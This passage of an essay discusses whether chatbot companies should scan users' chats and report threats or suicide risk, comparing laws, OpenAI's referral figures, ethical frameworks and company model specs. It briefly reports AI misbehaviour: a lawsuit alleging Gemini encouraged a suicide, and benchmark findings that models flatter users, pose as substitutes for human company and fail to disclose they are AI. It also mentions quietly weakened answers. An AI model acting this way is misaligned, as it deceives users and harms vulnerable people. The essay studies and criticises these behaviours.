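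When the user's own life is at risk, his objection to being reported counts for much more than when he threatens someone else. Confiding may also help keep him safe, and he can easily stop if he fears a report. A California appeal court drew a similar line for therapists in 1978, when it refused to extend the Tarasoff duty to a patient who had taken her own life. The court was concerned that requiring therapists to disclose such risks would damage treatment.

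Police can also make a crisis worse. About a fifth of the people killed in The Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States had shown signs of mental illness. That figure doesn't measure the danger of a typical welfare check, since officers carry out a great many and most end without violence. But a suicidal man may be holding a weapon when they arrive, and a few people try to provoke officers into shooting them. Even if the visit is peaceful, his neighbours may see it, and he may end up in hospital without having chosen to go.

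Futurism reported that many people raised this danger when OpenAI's practice of reporting users became widely known in 2025. Futurism also asked how the company would find a user's exact location, and how it would protect people from swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to send armed police to another person's home. An attacker could open an account in a victim's name and type threats into it. A reviewer who saw only the chat would have no obvious way to tell that the victim hadn't written them. This is a reason for companies to pass on what they know about how an account was created, along with any doubts about who was using it.

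Never calling for help can also do harm. Suppose a man writes that he has taken an overdose, has named no trusted contact and refuses to ring anyone. An ambulance might save him, and many people who survive are later glad they did. Crisis helplines face this situation regularly. The American 988 line asks its counsellors to use the least invasive response that will work, and to send emergency services without the caller's agreement only as a last resort. A chatbot company could do the same, first asking the man for his address and whether he would accept an ambulance. Where possible, it could request medical help rather than police. In Denver, for instance, a mental health clinician and a paramedic answer some emergency calls together.

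OpenAI has been more willing to involve the authorities when the user is a teenager. In September 2025, Altman planned for the company to try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't reach them and harm seemed imminent, to contact the authorities.

The division between suicide and violence also doesn't work when someone intends both, as the former bank analyst said he did. Lior describes a lawsuit against Google in which a father alleges that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, yet the company never restricted it, even after he uploaded photographs of knives. Lior thinks there are reasons for a duty to cover self-harm as well, possibly through a warning to relatives or an emergency contact.

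Telling a friend or relative usually involves less force than telling the police, and that person may recognize at once that an alarming letter is from a novel. If the user chose the contact in advance, as with OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, the alert barely breaches the user's confidence. Contacting someone the user didn't choose is a much greater breach, and notifying parents can put a user at risk if their home is unsafe.

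Relatives are a more awkward choice when the danger is to others. A brother may be able to take a gun out of the house that evening, long before police could get permission to search for it. But he may also warn the user about the report, or be the person the user is angriest with. The attack in Tumbler Ridge began at a family home. A company that can't tell whether a relative would help, warn the user or be in danger should let people who can find out more decide whom to tell.

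### Laws on reporting

OpenAI broke no law by staying silent in June 2025. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that Canadian law allows an organisation to disclose personal information in an emergency but does not require it. The US Stored Communications Act similarly permits emergency disclosure without requiring it. The Act generally forbids communication services from giving the contents of messages to the government, but makes an exception if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

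Van Dort proposes a duty to report, modelled on the American system for material showing the sexual abuse of children. US providers that find such material must report it to the CyberTipline, run by a non-profit centre that forwards reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 if they fail to report, but the law doesn't require them to search for the material. For threats, Van Dort suggests that providers send what their systems flag to a similar tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

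Independent experts would have no commercial interest in the decision, and they could see reports from several companies at once, which would help them spot scattered warning signs like those in Tumbler Ridge. But threats are harder to review than abusive images, because the reviewer has to predict what somebody will do, whereas an abusive image is itself illegal and mainly has to be recognised. If companies had to forward everything their software flagged, the tipline would receive the private writing of many harmless people, including the novelist. Sending only what a company's own reviewers had confirmed would be more proportionate.

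The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act's drafters had in mind services that store users' content, and it is less clear how the duty applies to a conversation with a chatbot.

Canada has moved towards regulating chatbots since the shooting, but its politicians and experts have disagreed about how. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged ministers to include consumer chatbots in a revised version of an online safety bill that lapsed in 2025. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, opposed using that bill to respond to calls for companies to report more private chats. The bill had exempted private messages,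 and confiding in a chatbot is much more like writing a private message than posting in public.

On June 10, 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, new legislation on social media and chatbots. The bill would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026). Companies that run chatbots would have a duty to act responsibly, which includes reducing the risk of harmful content and having crisis protocols for cases such as self-harm and suicide, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). Such a protocol could help a user in distress without reporting them to anyone. A duty to report threats would be a separate and much more intrusive rule, and the arguments for crisis support should not be used to justify it.

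Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists the documents that prosecutors demanded, including OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting possible crimes. In June, Florida became the first US state to sue the company, according to CNN Chile.

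Pressure like this may reveal how companies decide whether to report users, but it also pushes them towards reporting. A company can expect prosecutors, lawsuits and headlines if it doesn't report a user who later carries out an attack, while reporting a harmless user will probably never make the news. A law on reporting would therefore need to protect companies that carefully decide not to report, as well as punish those that ignore an obvious danger.

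### Figures on referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, which is the most direct published measure of how often a company reports its users for threats. The company has over 900 million users, so this is about one referral for every four million people. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, it made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals it would make in six months at the third-quarter rate.

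OpenAI also publishes how often governments ask it for data, which is separate from the referrals it makes on its own initiative. From January to June 2026, it received 146 requests for content, 620 for other information such as account details, and 28 emergency requests.

To judge whether 200 referrals is too many or too few, OpenAI would have to find out from the police how many led them to a real danger, how many led to a visit to someone harmless, and whether anybody was hurt. It could also publish how many cases its reviewers considered but decided not to report, which would have included the June 2025 account, and check a sample of those cases later.

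## Frameworks for respectful design compared

Deciding how many needless police visits are worth one prevented attack, or who may read the novelist's chapters, depends on a general view of what a company owes its users. Even complete figures on referrals would not be enough for OpenAI to settle these questions. People have borrowed views of this kind from medicine, law, psychology, public health and moral philosophy.

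### The four principles of medical ethics

The American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published the best-known framework in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They argued that four principles underlie most people's moral judgements about medicine:

- Respect for autonomy: let competent people make their own decisions, and help them to do so.
- Beneficence: act for the patient's good.
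- Non-maleficence: avoid causing harm.
- Justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

None of the four principles always takes priority. If two conflict, the doctor has to weigh them, and she may override one only if she has a realistic prospect of achieving her aim, there is no better alternative, and she infringes it as little as possible.

These conditions rule out secretly softening the answers given to the novelist, because a visible banner could protect a user in danger and still leave the novelist in charge of her book. Justice adds a duty to check whether a classifier makes more mistakes about some groups than others, which is easy to forget when thinking about one user at a time.

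K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert objected in 1990 that the principles work like chapter headings. They remind people what to think about, but no underlying theory determines which principle should take priority. The conditions narrow disagreement, but two reviewers could still apply all four principles to the 60-year-old who would rather talk about his garden than call a helpline, and reach opposite conclusions.

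Beneficence also suits a doctor's job better than a chatbot's. A patient goes to a doctor for her health, whereas the novelist came to the chatbot for help with a chapter.

### The chatbot as fiduciary

A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or investment adviser, must act in another person's interests because that person relies on them and can't easily check their work. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" because of the power that people's data gives them. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) instead argues that companies should accept the responsibilities of an adviser because they design chatbots to seem attentive, understanding and competent to advise.

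The central duty is loyalty, which forbids a fiduciary to profit at the client's expense without her consent. Erickson draws design rules from this duty. A chatbot should not prolong conversations if this damages the user's mental health, and it should change its behaviour when she shows signs of distress. It should disclose any conflict of interest that would make a reasonable person think it is compromised. For example, if payday lenders fund the company, the chatbot should say so before advising anyone on a small-business loan. It should also ask users about their privacy preferences, and share what they confide only with their explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation.

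Safety measures can involve conflicts of interest too. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's guide to how its models should behave, listed three goals, one of which was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A loyal adviser could have such a goal, but the novelist would be entitled to know if it was the reason for a refusal.

One objection to a duty of loyalty is that a chatbot is only a tool. Erickson accepts that ordinary tools have no such duty, but replies that a chatbot guides people through many parts of their lives, imitates a personal relationship and adapts to each user's psychology. Even if a chatbot can't have the duty, the company that designs and runs it could.

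That last point is enough to answer the objection. The rest of the reply seems to let a company escape the duty by making its chatbot colder, even though the company would still hold six weeks of the novelist's drafts. Balkin's version avoids this problem because the duty depends on the data, not on the chatbot's manner.

Another objection is that a fiduciary might override the user's wishes for her own good, for example by refusing to recommend the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the fiduciary could refuse egregious requests, such as illegal ones, and still give an adult information about vaping along with a warning. To decide which requests to refuse, it could consider whether the harm is sudden or gradual, how severe and likely it is, and whether it affects anyone else. Erickson admits that each case will take careful judgement.

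The duties of human fiduciaries partly support this reply. An American lawyer, for example, must let a client reject a settlement even if the lawyer thinks the decision is foolish. But Erickson's factors are less helpful in the case of the 60-year-old. The possible harm to him is as severe as any could be, but it is not very likely tonight, and he is the one most affected.

Divided loyalty is a deeper problem for fiduciary design. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that the directors of an online company already owe duties to its shareholders, and that they cannot also be loyal to users whose attention the company sells. Erickson accepts that fiduciary design could reduce engagement in the short term, but expects it to build trust later. That may be true, but a company under short-term financial pressure may not wait. Doctors and lawyers have conflicts too, and most of them stay honest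 because a court or a professional body can punish them.

### Autonomy support

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people do well when they can meet three needs: autonomy, competence and connection with others. Autonomy here means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts, so a person can rely on a friend or a chatbot and still be autonomous.

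The theory offers practical advice on how to set limits. In an experiment Deci and colleagues published in 1994, people came to see more value in a dull computer task if the experimenter explained its purpose, admitted that it was boring and avoided pressuring them. A banner designed this way would explain to the novelist why it had appeared, acknowledge that the scene might be fiction, and let her turn it off for this book.

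However, the theory is mainly about how free people feel. The novelist might feel free while the service secretly gave her weaker answers, and a company that measured only her experience would not detect the problem.

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, have tried to build a chatbot that supports people without making them dependent. They don't rely on self-determination theory, but their aim is similar. Their system works from a structured record of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, commitments, stress and vulnerability. A small program uses this record, the conversation and stored memories to produce a "care signal" between 0 and 1. The higher the signal, the more cautiously the model writes one of five candidate replies. Four other programs then score every candidate, and the system sends the one with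 the highest total:

U = A − D − 1.25C + 0.35S

Here A is support for the user's autonomy, D is the risk of dependency, C is the risk of coercion and S is supportiveness. The weights reflect a moral judgement, since a point of coercion risk lowers the score more than three times as much as a point of supportiveness raises it.

In 200 invented test conversations, the full system averaged 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.34 for one trained on pairs of better and worse replies. About four-fifths of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from lower coercion scores. Autonomy scores barely moved, from 3.79 to 3.81. Always giving the cautious reply scored −0.15, worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so caution alone did not make the chatbot more respectful.

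The same scoring programs chose the replies and then graded them, which favours the full system. In the human check, one person compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the full system's in 14. Manir and Oates tested only the ordinary fine-tuned model on real conversations, and its average fell to 0.04 across the ten they tried. Whether the full system helps real people is therefore unknown.

The design also reduces privacy, because the system has to estimate how vulnerable a user is and store details about her to avoid pressuring her. Its estimates correlated fairly well (0.67) with the labels in the test set, but those labels described invented people. Such a chatbot might give the novelist gentler replies but also keep a lasting record of her supposed fragility.

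### Harm reduction

Supporters of harm reduction try to limit the damage from risky behaviour without requiring anyone to stop. In 1984 drug users in Amsterdam began exchanging used needles for clean ones to prevent infections. The approach later expanded to include supervised injection sites. Brandon Marshall and colleagues reported in 2011 that overdose deaths near the site in Vancouver fell by 35% after it opened, compared with 9% in the rest of the city.

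The main rule is to stay in contact and accept people as they are. A chatbot that insists that he call a helpline may drive the 60-year-old away, just as a clinic that insists on abstinence loses patients who aren't ready for it. The chatbot could instead talk to him about his garden, ask now and then how he is, and help him plan what to do if the night gets worse. On this view, a ban is usually a mistake, because it ends contact and punishes him for being honest.

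The comparison with drug use is limited because people can inject drugs more safely, but there is no safer way to die by suicide. A chatbot must therefore never help with a method, and should encourage anyone at risk to keep away from anything they might use. If the allegations in the Raine family's lawsuit are true, staying in contact with a chatbot isn't always protective either.

### The ethics of care

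The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that moral theories had paid too much attention to rules and rights, and too little to relationships. Philosophers who developed this idea start from the fact that everyone depends on others at some point. For them, the moral question is what a particular person needs and who can respond.

Joan Tronto identified four qualities of good care: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and paying attention to how the person responds. Nel Noddings went further and held that caring is incomplete until the other person receives it as care. By this standard, showing the novelist the same banner every night for six weeks is poor care even if the wording is perfect, because nobody has noticed how she responds to it. A better design would ask her once and remember the answer.

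Tronto also recognised that carers can come to believe they know what people need better than those people do. A company could easily use the language of care to excuse constant observation.

Software may also be incapable of caring. If so, a chatbot with a caring manner may encourage a lonely man to depend on something that has no concern for him. Defenders can reply that the care comes from the people who design the service, much as a well-run hospital's procedures reflect the care of the people who wrote them. This is plausible for a safety plan or a helpline banner, but not for a chatbot's claim to have missed someone.

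### The EUDAIMONIA test

How often chatbots imitate closeness is something that researchers can measure. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, wrote a Social AI Design Code and tested 26 language models against it. They drew on two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, advice from safety staff at AI companies, and work with lawyers in cases over young people's deaths. The code has three principles:

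1. A chatbot should be open and consistent about not being human.
2. It should protect people's relationships with each other, so it should not flatter users, claim feelings or offer itself as a substitute for friends.
3. It should not use hooks to keep people talking for longer than is useful to them.

These are defaults, and an informed adult can override them, for instance by asking for role-play.

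The test uses 969 opening messages. Of these, 322 are real messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest are AI-rewritten versions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether each reply broke the relevant requirements, in 3,147 checks. Judges from two other companies ranked the models in almost the same order.

| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% |
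| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek and Qwen models | around 60% |

Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led older models to break the code, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models and do not show how often models break it in ordinary use. Grok, made by xAI, went from the worst score (67.3% for Grok 3) to the best in 19 months. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Grok 4.7 on this test, although they did better on a general test of ability. Letting models reason longer before answering made no real difference.

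Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the opening messages were public, which might have given them an advantage. But they also had the lowest scores, 20.1% and 24.0%, on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept secret.

Across all the models, the two most common failures each occurred in 63% of the relevant checks. In one, the chatbot didn't mention that it was an AI when a user seemed to treat it as a person. In the other, it presented itself as a comfort or a substitute for human company when someone was upset or having trouble in a relationship. Flattery was next at 54%. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI.

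Huang and colleagues do not claim that a single bad reply harms anyone, and they did not follow real users over time. Some of their requirements are open to dispute. Care ethicists might well want a chatbot to comfort someone at two in the morning and then encourage them to call a friend, but a strict judge could count the comfort as a violation.

The code would also undermine Erickson's argument if companies followed it fully. A chatbot that never seemed human would invite less of the trust on which Erickson bases the fiduciary duty, though people would presumably still confide in it.

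The code does not cover scanning or reporting, but under it a chatbot should drop a role-play if the user shows signs of dependence, which requires assessing the user.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

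OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that models should follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result, because if OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. This is a respectable argument for user freedom, although OpenAI still sets the outer limits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new passage on paternalism, according to which a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what she "really" wants. It may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. This amounts to rejecting hypothetical consent as a substitute for asking. ChatGPT could ask the novelist whether the midnight chapters are upsetting her, but not decide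 on her behalf that the book would be better without them.

In the revised Spec, care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. This is closer to professional diligence than to Gilligan's idea of care. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed earlier sections that asked models to love humanity and be curious. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases like the novelist's.

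The revised Spec includes guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. This could help the novelist, because the model could use her remark about the book from the first week when replying in the sixth. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use such information silently or naturally where possible, so she may find it hard to tell which memory has shaped an answer.

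Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is longer and relies more on character than on rules. It asks Claude to lean towards autonomy when an adult wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves. Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing without moralising or trying to make them use Claude more. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it wants them to have other people to turn to.

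Under its honesty rules, Claude may decline a request without giving reasons, but it must not present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. This matters because Anthropic's service can add hidden instructions that steer Claude's next reply. If such an instruction led Claude to leave something out of the novelist's scene, Claude should make the omission clear.

Claude must also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, a rule Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Huang and colleagues' design code is stricter. It requires disclosure as soon as a user appears to treat the chatbot as a person, even if the user hasn't asked, so a model can follow Anthropic's rule and still fail the code's test. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse on that requirement than Opus 4.7.

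In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft focuses instead on human control, which it ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

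Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes a plan by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for systems that stay subordinate and controllable and serve human interests. But the human in control could be the user or the company, and their interests can differ. For example, a model could accept every shutdown order while Microsoft scanned a user's drafts without telling her.

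OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents leave a similar gap. Anthropic lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and tells Claude not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. But its document does not limit the company's own classifiers, reviewers or reports to the police. OpenAI's Spec also governs the model, and the company's rules for handling flagged users are in other policies.

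An honest model can therefore be part of a service that is not open with its users. With ChatGPT's safety routing, for instance, each model could have answered truthfully without the subscriber knowing about the switch between models. To prevent this, a company would have to apply its promises about honesty and human agency to the whole service, including the parts that produce no messages for the user.

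### The novelist under each framework

The table shows what each framework implies for the novelist. "Open" means that the rules described above do not settle the question.

| Framework | May it scan? | Must it tell her? | May it step in? | May it inform others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four principles | Yes, if useful and no more intrusive than necessary | Yes | With a banner or a question | Only in grave danger |
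| Fiduciary | Yes, for her benefit | Yes, including the company's own interests | As an adviser | With her permission, or in extraordinary circumstances |
| Autonomy support | Yes, for reasons she could accept | Yes, with the reasons | By offering choices | If she chose the person |
| Harm reduction | Yes, unless it drives people away | Yes, to keep her trust | Without conditions or bans | As a last resort |
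| Ethics of care | Yes, if someone responds to what it finds | Yes | By asking, and heeding the answer | Someone close, after talking to her |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Open | The model must be truthful about what it does | By raising concerns and leaving the decision to her | Open |
| Anthropic's constitution | Open | Claude must not disguise a weakened answer | With care, but without moralising | Not on Claude's own initiative; otherwise open |
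| Microsoft's draft code | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Under all five general frameworks, a company could use software to scan the novelist's chapters if it told her so. It could also show her a banner or ask about the letter to the sister. None of the frameworks gives the company a reason to call the police about her. They agree least on hidden changes to the answers she gets, which a designer who cared only about how free she felt might allow.

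The frameworks agree more easily about her because she is in no danger. Suppose the other user, who sends the same messages and means them, declines every offer of help and asks the chatbot to tell nobody. Beneficence gives the company a reason to alert his sister anyway. A supporter of harm reduction would worry that he will stop talking, and a fiduciary would look for his permission. A defender of the ethics of care would want to know what the sister is like, which the company has no good way to find out. Most of this conflict would disappear if he had named a trusted contact while he was well, but many users never name one.

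Attention also conflicts with privacy. A chatbot that responds to the particular person, as the ethics of care recommends, needs a fair amount of information about her, and Manir and Oates's system keeps a file on her. One compromise is to let users write part of the file themselves. The novelist could enter her goal ("finish a novel whose main character dies") and a boundary ("ask me once, then leave it"), and delete both when the book is done. The company could not treat these entries as proof that she was safe, but the chatbot would at least start from what she had chosen to tell it.

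Loyalty to the user is hardest to maintain when she threatens somebody else. Erickson allows a fiduciary to share information in a criminal investigation. This clearly covers a company that answers a police request, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that starts the investigation by sending the police a chat. Lawyers face the same problem, and their confidentiality rules include a written exception for preventing deaths, which a client can read before confiding anything. A chatbot company that wanted its users' trust could publish and follow an equally specific exception.
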